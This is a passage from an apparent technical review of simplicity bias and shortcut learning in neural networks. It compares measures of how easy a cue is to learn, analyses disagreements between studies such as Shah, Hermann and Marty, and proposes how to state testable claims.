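| Small-margin 5 slabs or large-margin 7 slabs (Shah and colleagues) | Margin, set against nonlinearity | Range, predictivity | Width and spacing of slabs |
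| Digits or vehicles (Shah and colleagues) | None separately | Area of each half | Nonlinearity, signal magnitude, noise, linear decodability |
| Amplification (Hermann and colleagues) | Signal magnitude | Noise-to-signal ratio, predictivity, ambient dimension | Strength of kernel features |
| Size of circle (Hermann and colleagues) | Footprint | Predictivity, image size | Signal magnitude |
| Nesting (Hermann and colleagues) | Degree of nonlinearity | Amplification before nesting | Linear decodability, probably size in the input |
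| Degree of shortcut (Qiu and colleagues) | Degree of nonlinearity | Size of each bit, predictivity | Footprint |
| Length of parity (Paren) | Ambient dimension, footprint and degree together | Predictivity | All three rise together |
| Number of watermarks (Marty and colleagues) | Description length | Footprint | Degree of nonlinearity |

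## Measuring ease in networks and natural images

In an artificial dataset, the experimenter decides how large, linear or noisy each cue is. Nobody sets these properties in a photograph, so researchers have to measure how easy its cues are to learn, usually with a network. Most measures produce a single score, which does not show what made the cue easy. Some measures also require training a network on the same task whose outcome the score is meant to explain.

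### Linear decodability before training

Hermann and Lampinen tested whether the decodability of features in an untrained network predicts which ones the network keeps after training. Each image in their Trifeature dataset contains one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, at a random position and angle. They measured how well classifiers could decode each feature from untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks. Each classifier chose among seven values of one feature, so guessing would give 14.3% accuracy.

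In both networks, colour was the most decodable feature, followed by shape and then texture. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50.

They then trained both architectures on images in which two features always went together. If every triangle is red and every trapezoid orange, for example, either colour or shape is enough to determine the label. They then measured how decodable each feature was on images in which the features varied independently. After training on paired colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so. After training on paired shape and texture, shape was more decodable. The neglected feature was sometimes harder to decode than in the untrained network, even though it had predicted every training label.

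The untrained ranking was therefore right for both pairs in both architectures. But this is a small test, because the ranking was the same in both architectures and a random ordering of three features would get both pairs right one time in six. Decodability after training also measures what a network represents, which may differ from what it uses to make decisions. The dataset of large letters made of small ones doesn't provide another such test, because Hermann and Lampinen did not train networks on a version in which both letters predicted the label.

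A separate experiment with bits did measure decisions, and the ranking sometimes failed there. The inputs contained a linear cue and an XOR cue that was right 90% of the time. Before training, a linear classifier could read the linear cue from the last hidden layer with about 75% accuracy but could not read the XOR cue. When the linear cue was right 80% of the time, the trained network preferred it, although the XOR cue was right more often. When the linear cue was right only 65% of the time, the network learned it first, as decodability predicted, but ended up relying more on the XOR cue.

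Networks trained on harder features were also less consistent with one another. Hermann and Lampinen compared pairs of networks by correlating the distances between their activations for different images. The average correlation was 0.62 for networks trained to classify shape and 0.41 for networks trained to classify texture, the harder feature.

### Why decodability depends on the network

In AlexNet, all three features became less decodable in the later, fully connected layers. This may be partly because a linear classifier has far fewer inputs there. The last convolutional layer outputs 9,216 numbers, but Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed the next layer to 29 units.

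Letters were far less decodable from ResNet-50's last convolutional layer than from AlexNet, even though that layer outputs about 100,000 numbers, so size cannot explain the difference between the architectures. ResNet-50 has many more layers, and passing an image through more random layers may make its features harder to recover.

A cue can also be nonlinear in the pixels but easy to decode from a network. For example, one class might have vertical stripes and the other horizontal, both at random offsets. Shifting the stripes by half a period swaps the bright and dark pixels, so no linear rule on the pixels can classify all the images correctly. But even random filters respond differently to vertical and horizontal edges. If a network averages each filter's positive responses over the image, a linear classifier can use those averages to separate the two classes.

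The reverse can happen when a white patch appears on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A linear rule on the pixels separates these classes easily, but a network that averages its responses over the whole image produces nearly the same activations for both. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case in which the position of a patch indicates whether a digit is odd or even. Only a network that responds to position, such as a fully connected one, can use this shortcut.

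### Prediction depth and usable information

Murali and colleagues measure ease by how many layers a trained network needs to classify an image. At each layer, they find the 29 training images with the most similar activations and predict the class from them. The prediction depth, a measure Baldock and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the earliest layer from which this prediction stays the same. An image that the network classifies as a cow from layer 3 onwards has a depth of 3.

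To test it, Murali and colleagues stacked pairs of images as Shah and colleagues had done, with the shortcut on top and the core cue below. Each half predicted every training label. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images, then blanked out the top half of the test images. An accuracy close to 50% means the network relied on the shortcut. The table gives the average over four runs, with standard deviations.

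| Shortcut (average depth) | Core cue (average depth) | Accuracy without shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vehicles (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0 ± 0.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8 ± 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 vehicles (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3 ± 1.1% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5 ± 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 vehicles (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5 ± 0.7% |
| Japanese characters, one class marked with a patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.8 ± 20.0% |

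When the average depths differed by at least 1.7 layers, the network relied almost entirely on the half with the smaller depth. In the last row, the depths differed by 1.1 layers, and the half the network relied on varied between runs. Murali and colleagues suggest that the random starting weights determine the outcome when depths are close. Footprint is another possible explanation, because the patch covers only 25 pixels, fewer than the strokes of a digit.

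These experiments do not separate depth from linearity. As a check, Murali and colleagues ranked the datasets by how uncertain a group of linear models was about them, and got the same order. A measure that uses no deep network could therefore have predicted the same results.

They relate depth to usable information, which measures how much a given family of models can learn about the label from the input. Ordinary mutual information is unsuitable because encrypting an image without loss leaves it unchanged, although the label becomes much harder to predict. The usable information in one example is

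$$\log_2 p(y\mid x)-\log_2 p(y),$$

where a model trained with the inputs gives the first probability and a model trained without them gives the second. If two classes are equally common and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, the example contains 0.85 bits of usable information.

Murali and colleagues argue that a dataset with sufficiently small depths has more usable information than one with large depths. Their proof also requires the gap in depth to be large compared with the number of layers above it, but their stated assumptions do not guarantee this.

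Both measures were applied to chest X-rays, where the task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a network can use the drain as a shortcut. In a 121-layer network, the average depth was 53 when all the patients with pneumothorax had drains and 75 when none did. Usable information was higher with drains, and the AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.74 without. The healthy patients were the same in both cases, but treated and untreated patients may differ in more than the drain.

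In another experiment, a ResNet-18 learned from photographs in which 90% of cows stood on grass and 90% of birds were on water. It classified 59.9% of test images correctly when the backgrounds were reversed. Training on a balanced set raised this to 80.2% and shifted the prediction depths towards later layers. This shift fits the idea that the network needed fewer layers to recognise the background than the animal, but it does not show which property of the background was responsible.

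### Alignment with the tangent kernel

Lim and colleagues score a set of candidate labels by how well it fits the neural tangent kernel, computed from the gradients of an ordinary network. Let $K$ contain the kernel's similarity for each pair of images, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$, and let $g$ contain a label of $+1$ or $-1$ for each image. The score is

$$A(K,g)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}}\left\langle v_i,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right\rangle^2.$$

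For a kernel with eigenvalues 3 and 1, labels that match the first eigenvector score 0.95 and labels that match the second score 0.32. Under squared error, a network whose kernel stays fixed learns the first set of labels faster. Lim and colleagues call this score "availability", but it differs from the over-reliance that Hermann and colleagues measure. The score even rises when the shortcut becomes more predictive.

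In pretrained ResNet-18 networks, the shortcut label scored higher than the true label after 1,000 training steps with cross-entropy, by 0.015 on Waterbirds and 0.020 on CelebA. The reported spread for Waterbirds, ±0.045, is three times the difference. The spread may be a misprint, since Lim and colleagues describe the shortcut label's advantage as consistent across runs.

The difference also depends on very few images. Each score uses 500 training images. The two sets of Waterbirds labels disagree on only 1.3% of the training set, or about six images in 500, and all of the images they disagree on show waterbirds on land.

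Changing these labels makes the classes more uneven, which can raise the score even if the background is no easier to learn. ResNet-18's final activations are never negative, and the last layer's weights started at zero. The initial kernel therefore has no negative entries, and its top eigenvector can have the same sign for every image. If this eigenvector is nearly constant, its contribution to the score is proportional to the square of the average label. With 78% landbirds, that square is 0.31 for the true labels and 0.34 for the shortcut labels. This effect alone could raise the score by as much as 0.03, which is more than the difference on Waterbirds.

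Lim and colleagues encountered a related problem when they trained a network from scratch on Waterbirds images with smaller birds. The network first classified everything as a landbird. Labels based only on the background scored lower than the true labels throughout training, yet the network's final predictions followed the background more closely.

Their stronger evidence comes from photographs of cats and dogs in which 95% of the cats, but only 5% of the dogs, were dark. In a network without pretraining, the shortcut label scored higher than the true label both early and late in training, and the network relied more on the shortcut. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains cats and dogs, the true label scored higher and the network relied more on it. Since the photographs were the same, the difference must come from pretraining.

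### Scores for whole networks and examples

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* scores a network rather than a cue, by comparing the network's sensitivity to gradual changes across an image (low frequencies) with its sensitivity to fine detail (high frequencies). The procedure takes two images from different classes and gradually mixes the low-frequency part of one into the other, leaving the rest unchanged. It records how much the logit changes along the way, relative to the size of the change in the image, then repeats this with the high-frequency part. The score is the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity, and a larger ratio indicates a stronger simplicity bias.

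The experiments used CLIP models, which learn from images and their captions. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 version had a ratio of 1.59, which rose to 2.42 with a smoother activation function. An earlier measure, which mixes whole images, hardly changed, so only the ratio indicates that the smoother function strengthened simplicity bias.

Training also changes the score. Before fine-tuning, the reported sensitivities on CIFAR-10 give a ratio of 0.82 for ResNet-50 and 1.12 for the deeper ResNet-101. After fine-tuning, the order reverses, with ratios of 1.59 and 0.57. A network with a high ratio should use broad areas of colour more easily than fine texture, but the experiments did not test competing cues.

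*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* instead scores whole training examples by their early loss in a small language model, Pythia-70M, trained for a third of a pass through about 262,000 maths problems with answers. Clustering the loss curves classified about 38% of the examples as hard. Repeating these during fine-tuning improved the accuracy of larger models by up to 18% in relative terms. In a comparison with equal amounts of training, repeating random examples made little difference, and repeating easy ones reduced accuracy.

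These results show that early loss is useful for choosing training data, but they do not show which features the examples contain. The paper assumes that an example has a low loss because the model has found an easy feature in it. In its theorems, features are instead directions in which the inputs vary, and a simplified transformer learns the directions with the most variance first. The experiments do not check whether examples with a high early loss depend on directions with little variance.

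### The circularity problem

If "easy" means "learned early", no result could refute the claim that networks learn easy features first. The claim is testable only if researchers can measure ease without observing what the network learns on the task.

| Measure | What it scores | Training it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Linear decodability | A named cue | None on the task; only a linear classifier on frozen activations |
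| Kernel alignment | A set of labels | None, if computed from the initial weights |
| Uncertainty of linear models | Examples or a dataset | Linear models trained on the dataset |
| Prediction depth and usable information | Examples or a dataset | A network trained on the dataset |
| Frequency ratio | A network | None beyond the network being scored |
| Early loss | Examples | A small model trained briefly on the task |

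Linear decodability and kernel alignment avoid the problem when researchers compute them before the network trains on the task. The network can be pretrained, as long as it has not seen the task. But Lim and colleagues made their numerical comparison after 1,000 training steps, when training could already have changed the kernel. Researchers can also compute the frequency ratio before training, but they must determine separately which frequencies carry each cue.

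Whether prediction depth is circular as an explanation depends on how researchers use it. In the experiment with stacked images, the depths describe each half as a separate dataset, so they could have failed to predict which half a network would rely on when given both. In the chest X-ray experiment, the depths come from networks already trained on images with drains, so they can help detect a shortcut but do not independently explain why the network learned it.

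Murali and colleagues call a shortcut "harmful" if breaking its correlation with the label makes the training task harder for the model, so it is partly circular to conclude that harmful shortcuts are easy. Their measurements of accuracy without the shortcut are better evidence because they do not depend on this definition.

Early loss has the same problem for the small model, but it can still predict which examples will be difficult for a larger model. In one comparison, choosing examples with Pythia-70M improved the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 about as much as choosing them with Phi-2 itself.

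A feature's decodability before training may reflect some other property that makes it easy to learn. In the Trifeature images, all three features occupy the same pixels, so footprint cannot explain why colour came first. But colour differs from texture in signal magnitude and in how directly a linear rule can extract it from the pixels. To show that decodability itself matters, an experiment would have to change it while keeping these other properties fixed.

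### What tests on photographs cannot separate

Hermann and colleagues found that networks trained on the Waterbirds dataset were more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier would be. Each Waterbirds image combines a bird from one photograph with a background from another, so researchers can choose how often the two match. The bird defines the label, so a classifier that recognised every bird would not need the background, however often it matched. Networks trained on CelebA also over-relied on a shortcut.

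If every image shows the core cue clearly, this comparison shows that predictivity alone cannot explain the networks' behaviour. But some birds may be small or partly hidden. If a bird looks equally like either class and the background matches the label 95% of the time, the best guess follows the background. Some of the apparent over-reliance on the background could therefore be a reasonable response to unclear images.

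Removing patches or colour from the background made the networks rely more on the bird, as adding noise did. These manipulations provide better evidence than accuracy alone because they change only the background.

Each change still affects several properties. Removing patches reduces both the background's footprint and its signal magnitude, and may make the background harder to decode. Removing colour reduces signal magnitude and can force the network to use texture, which may require a more nonlinear rule. Either change can make the background less predictive, because some grey or incomplete backgrounds no longer show clearly whether they are land or water.

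## Claims that conflict because "easy" changes meaning

Studies of simplicity bias sometimes disagree about whether a network relies too much on easy cues, or whether it ever learns the hard ones. In four of these disputes, much of the conflict disappears once we distinguish the properties each side calls "easy" and the training conditions each side assumes.

### Whether linear models over-rely on easy cues

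Hermann et al. conclude from their Theorem 3 that linear networks have no availability bias. But Nagarajan et al. and Puli et al. describe linear classifiers that rely on a shortcut even though the core cue predicts every label.

In Theorem 3, the more available cue is the one with the larger amplification $a_i$. The theorem measures reliance by the same sensitivity $\zeta_i$ as the result for the ReLU kernel. In the linear case, this measure cannot detect a preference, because the kernel has only one kernel feature and every fitted function is a multiple of it. If $f$ is the original function and $g$ the one after rescaling the cues by $b_1$ and $b_2$, then

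$$g(x)=\frac{b_1a_1^2\mu_1^2+b_2a_2^2\mu_2^2}{a_1^2\mu_1^2+a_2^2\mu_2^2}\,f(x).$$

Alignment ignores the overall size of a function, so it equals 1 for all positive $b_1$ and $b_2$, and its derivatives are all zero. The sensitivities to the two cues are therefore both zero. If these sensitivities measured reliance, the network would be using neither cue.

The fitted function does have a preference. The paper does not write it in terms of the underlying cue values $z_1$ and $z_2$, but substituting $x_i=a_iz_i$ gives

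$$f(x)\propto a_1^2\mu_1z_1+a_2^2\mu_2z_2.$$

If the cues vary independently within each class, the optimal classifier weights them by $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. When two cues are equally predictive and one is amplified by a factor of 3, the optimal weights are equal, but $f$ weights the amplified cue nine times as much as the other. On the grid of test values from Hermann and colleagues' experiments, $f$ would have a bias of about 0.89, where 1 means following only the amplified cue. Theorem 3 is correct about $\zeta_i$, but it does not show that linear models are unbiased.

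The linear networks in Hermann and colleagues' experiments showed relatively little bias, because amplifying a cue shrinks its best weight and leaves the best classifier's decisions unchanged. Hermann and colleagues do not make this argument, but it applies to logistic regression as well as to squared error. If there is no weight penalty and the classes overlap so that no linear rule separates them, the logistic loss has a minimum at finite weights, and the classifier at that minimum makes the same predictions whatever the size of each cue.

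In this setting, signal magnitude matters only if training stops early. The first gradient step from zero weights produces exactly the preference in $f$, and later steps gradually remove it.

A weight penalty makes the preference permanent. A cue that is three times as large needs only a third of the weight, which costs a ninth as much. For the two equally predictive cues above, suppose we minimise half the average squared error plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. The ratio of the larger cue's influence to the smaller one's is then

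$$\frac{1+\lambda}{1+\lambda/9}.$$

It is 1 without a penalty, 1.8 at $\lambda=1$ and 5.2 at $\lambda=10$, and it approaches 9 as the penalty grows.

Separable data have a similar effect under logistic loss, because training approaches the maximum-margin classifier and large cues again need less weight. Nagarajan and colleagues and Puli and colleagues both study separable data, so their results do not conflict with the absence of bias on overlapping data. In the linear networks of Lim and colleagues, by contrast, the shortcut improves the best linear fit because the core cue is noisy, and rescaling the inputs would not change that.

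In practice, the separable case usually applies to a linear classifier on raw pixels. The version of Waterbirds that Hermann and colleagues generated has far more coordinates per image than training images, and a linear rule can fit any labels on such data unless some images are exact linear combinations of others. A linear classifier trained on those pixels could therefore favour a cue because of its size.

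### Whether networks ever learn the complex cue

Shah and colleagues describe simplicity bias as extreme. When every cue predicts the label perfectly, their networks rely only on the simplest one and are "completely invariant" to the others. But Qiu and colleagues found that networks eventually learn the complex cue. Both groups define "easy" by nonlinearity, which Shah's group measures by the number of linear pieces and Qiu's by polynomial degree, so the difference in definition cannot explain much of the conflict. A more important difference is that the simple cues in Qiu's study sometimes failed to predict the label.

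LaBonte and Muthukumar provide evidence on why a shortcut's failures matter. Their main theorem shows that a linear shortcut suppresses an XOR cue, assuming the share of exceptions to the shortcut approaches zero as the number of coordinates grows. They also ran simulations with a constant share of exceptions, using 100 coordinates and ten hidden units.

When exceptions were common enough, the shortcut weights first grew and then shrank. Around step 500, several hidden units began to learn XOR. These units had small shortcut weights, while other units kept the shortcut. More units learned XOR when exceptions were more common. In runs with 50 hidden units and enough exceptions, the network eventually classified every example correctly.

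To estimate how long this takes, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a single idealised hidden unit. Its shortcut component grows until the signed logit on ordinary examples reaches $\gamma^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the share of exceptions. The XOR component, which starts at some small size $w_0$, then grows exponentially and overtakes the shortcut after a time of about

$$\tau^*=\frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}.$$

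One unit of time is $1/\eta$ steps, or 20 steps at the learning rate in the simulations. The table applies the formula with $w_0=0.001$, roughly the starting size in the simulations. The last row extends the same equations to a shortcut without exceptions, a case their result does not cover.

| Exceptions to the shortcut | Time until XOR overtakes it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18 |
| 1% | 84 |
| 0.1% | 570 |
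| None | About $10^{12}$ |

In these equations, "never learned" and "learned late" are the same process at different exception rates. With a perfectly predictive shortcut, the XOR component still grows, but too slowly to overtake the shortcut in any feasible training run.

The times are not reliable predictions for a whole network. The idealised unit carries both cues, but in the simulations different units learned them. The unit's equation for XOR also treats an upper bound on growth as the actual growth, so learning could take longer. And the formula gives an infinite time when $\lambda=0.5$, because the unit's output weight has to equal its shortcut component, which disappears at that point. The shortcut is useless there, yet Glasgow's theorem shows that networks learn XOR without difficulty.

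Predictivity does not fully explain the disagreement either, since Shah and colleagues' networks did not use the slab cues even when the linear cue sometimes failed. Repeating that experiment with new examples at every training step would show whether memorisation of a fixed training set explains the difference.

### Learned and used

"Learned" can also mean either that a network uses a cue or that its hidden units respond to it. The scrambling test of Shah and colleagues measures whether the network uses the cue. Scrambling the cue could leave the network's output unchanged even when hidden units respond to it, if the last layer gives those units no weight.

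Linear decodability measures what the hidden units represent, but a cue can be decodable before any training. Suppose a linear classifier decodes the core cue from a network's hidden units with 60% accuracy before training and 95% afterwards, and scrambling the cue leaves the trained network's output unchanged. The network has learned the cue without using it. If the accuracy is 60% both times, there is no sign that the network learned anything about the cue. To distinguish these cases, an experiment needs to measure decodability before and after training, as well as the effect of scrambling the cue on the output.

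The distinction affects when a remedy helps. Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer, assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the core cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that the separate groups of hidden units in their simulations justify this assumption, since retraining could give more weight to the group that learned XOR. But where XOR clearly overtook the shortcut, the network already used XOR. In the setting of their main theorem, the XOR components barely grow, so a new last layer would have little XOR signal to use. Retraining is most useful when the hidden units have learned the core cue but the output still follows the shortcut.

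### Whether simplicity beats predictivity

Hermann and colleagues write that "availability can override predictivity," and Shah and colleagues report that networks rely on the simplest cue even when it is less predictive. Marty and colleagues, however, predict that networks rely on the more predictive cue once there is enough training data, and their networks behaved as predicted.

The easy cue has a larger signal in the first study and fewer linear pieces in the second. In the third, a cue is easy if a network can learn it from few examples. All three results could hold at once, because each of these advantages can disappear under different conditions.

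If a network could represent any function, had unlimited data and reached the lowest possible squared error, its output would be the average label for each input. Its decisions would then be optimal, and neither the size nor the simplicity of a cue could outweigh how well it predicts the label. Any claim that networks favor simpler cues over more predictive ones therefore depends on a limit to the data, the training time, the functions the network can represent, or its ability to reach that minimum.

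A less predictive cue with a larger magnitude can dominate solely because the model learns it sooner. In one example, a linear model trains with squared error on unlimited data. A shortcut is 85% predictive, a core cue is 90% predictive, and the two vary independently within each class. The model ends up giving the core cue 1.24 times as much influence as the shortcut. But if the shortcut is amplified by a factor of 10, the first training step gives it about 80 times as much influence as the core cue.

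The larger cue also limits the learning rate, because large steps along it make training unstable. At half the largest stable learning rate, the core cue overtakes the shortcut after about 250 steps. With an amplification of 64, this takes about 10,000 steps, because the number of steps grows with the square of the amplification. More examples would not help, because the calculation assumes unlimited examples.

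Hermann and colleagues trained their networks for 5,000 steps by default (100 passes over 3,200 examples in batches of 64). The networks were mostly nonlinear, so we cannot use the calculation to work out how long they would have needed. But when an experiment uses only one schedule, we cannot tell whether a bias towards large cues would disappear with further training.

Marty and colleagues varied the number of training examples instead. They estimated how many bits a network needs to learn each cue by training it on data in which only that cue predicts the label. They used these estimates to predict the number of examples at which a network trained on all the cues should switch from one cue to another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across their experiments. This is a substantive test because the predictions came from separate training runs in which the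 cues did not compete. However, the networks switched gradually rather than all at once, as the ideal learner does.

The same method could test whether description length explains the slab experiment. If the networks needed about 10,000 more bits to learn the slabs than to learn the noisy linear cue, and using the linear cue added at least 0.1 bits per example, the switch to the slabs could come as late as 100,000 examples. The networks had only 40,000. A researcher could measure the actual difference in bits for the same networks, predict the switching point, and train with both fewer and more examples than predicted. If the networks still ignored the slabs well beyond that point, the prediction would be wrong and the dispute over nonlinearity would be real.

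Even if a network ends up relying on the more predictive cue, that cue may not be the core one. With enough data, Marty and colleagues' networks switched from relying on digit shape to relying on the watermarks.

### Why networks prefer digits to vehicles

Shah and colleagues trained networks on stacked images of digits and vehicles, and found that the networks used only the digits. The researchers attribute this to simplicity, treating the digit as the counterpart of their linear cue and the vehicle as the counterpart of a slab cue. The same result could also support the view that networks prefer large signals, or the view that they prefer cues with little noise.

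The way the images were built adds to the problem. MNIST digits are 28 by 28 pixels and grey, while CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 by 32 and in colour, so Shah and colleagues added a black border to the digits and copied each one into all three colour channels. Copying triples the number of coordinates that carry the digit and makes its signal vector $\sqrt3\approx1.7$ times as long, which is amplification in the sense of Hermann and colleagues.

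For each property, the table compares the two halves and lists a change that would test the property's influence. Comparisons marked "probably" are inferred from how the images look, not measured.

| Property | Difference between the halves | Possible test | What else the test changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin in pixel space | Probably larger for digits | Remove the vehicle photographs closest to the other class | Noise |
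| Signal magnitude | Probably larger for digits | Reduce the contrast of the digits | Margin |
| Ambient dimension | None; both halves share 6,144 coordinates | Add irrelevant pixels to see whether the preference grows | Size of the network's input |
| Footprint | Equal frames, but strokes fill only part of the digit's half | Halve the digit's height and width and double its contrast | Fine detail |
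| Degree of nonlinearity | Lower for digits | Invert the contrast of a random half of the digits in each class | Linear decodability, difference between class averages |
| Noise level | Probably lower for digits | Vary the digits at random along the difference between the average zero and the average one | Margin, and predictivity if the variation is large |
| Linear decodability | Probably higher for digits | Start from networks pretrained on other images | Nothing in the images |

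Reducing contrast is the simplest of these tests. Like amplification, it leaves the noise-to-signal ratio, predictivity and degree of nonlinearity unchanged. If networks switched to the vehicles once the digits were faint enough, nonlinearity alone could not explain the original preference. If they still relied on the digits at a hundredth of the original contrast, signal magnitude would be an unlikely explanation. Rescaling each half of the image separately before training would undo the reduction.

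Inverting the contrast of a randomly chosen half of the zeros and half of the ones would test nonlinearity more directly. The average image in both classes would then be a uniform mid-grey, so no single pixel would correlate with the label, but the digits would keep their shapes and their range of brightness. If the networks switched to using the vehicles, that would suggest they had preferred the digits because a nearly linear rule could classify them. Signal magnitude could still explain the preference if it is defined as the difference between class averages, because the inversion removes that difference too.

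Pretraining is the only test in the table that leaves every image unchanged. A researcher could compare two groups of networks, one in which digits are more decodable at the start and one in which vehicles are more decodable. If the preference followed decodability, the five properties computed from the images could not fully determine the preference. However, pretraining can also change other properties of the network, such as its kernel and the size of its activations.

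### What a testable claim has to state

"Networks prefer easy features" is too vague to test, because some measure of ease will usually favour whichever cue a network used. A paper that makes a claim of this kind should state:

- which part of the input is the cue, how to calculate the property that makes it easy, and in what space and at what scale;
- the network, the loss, any weight penalty, the number of training steps and examples, and whether the examples repeat;
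- whether the claim concerns what the network represents or what changes its output;
- how strongly an optimal classifier would rely on each cue in the same data;
- which other properties change when the experimenter changes the one under study.

A claim about ease also needs a stated result that would count against it, and researchers have to measure ease before they see the result. For stacked digits and vehicles, a testable claim might be that a randomly initialised ResNet-18, trained with cross-entropy on 50,000 fixed images for 100 passes and without a weight penalty, will still classify images by their digits after the digits' contrast falls to a tenth of the original. A test could scramble the digit half and the vehicle half of the test images separately. The claim would be false if accuracy fell to 50% with the vehicles scrambled and stayed the same with the digits scrambled.
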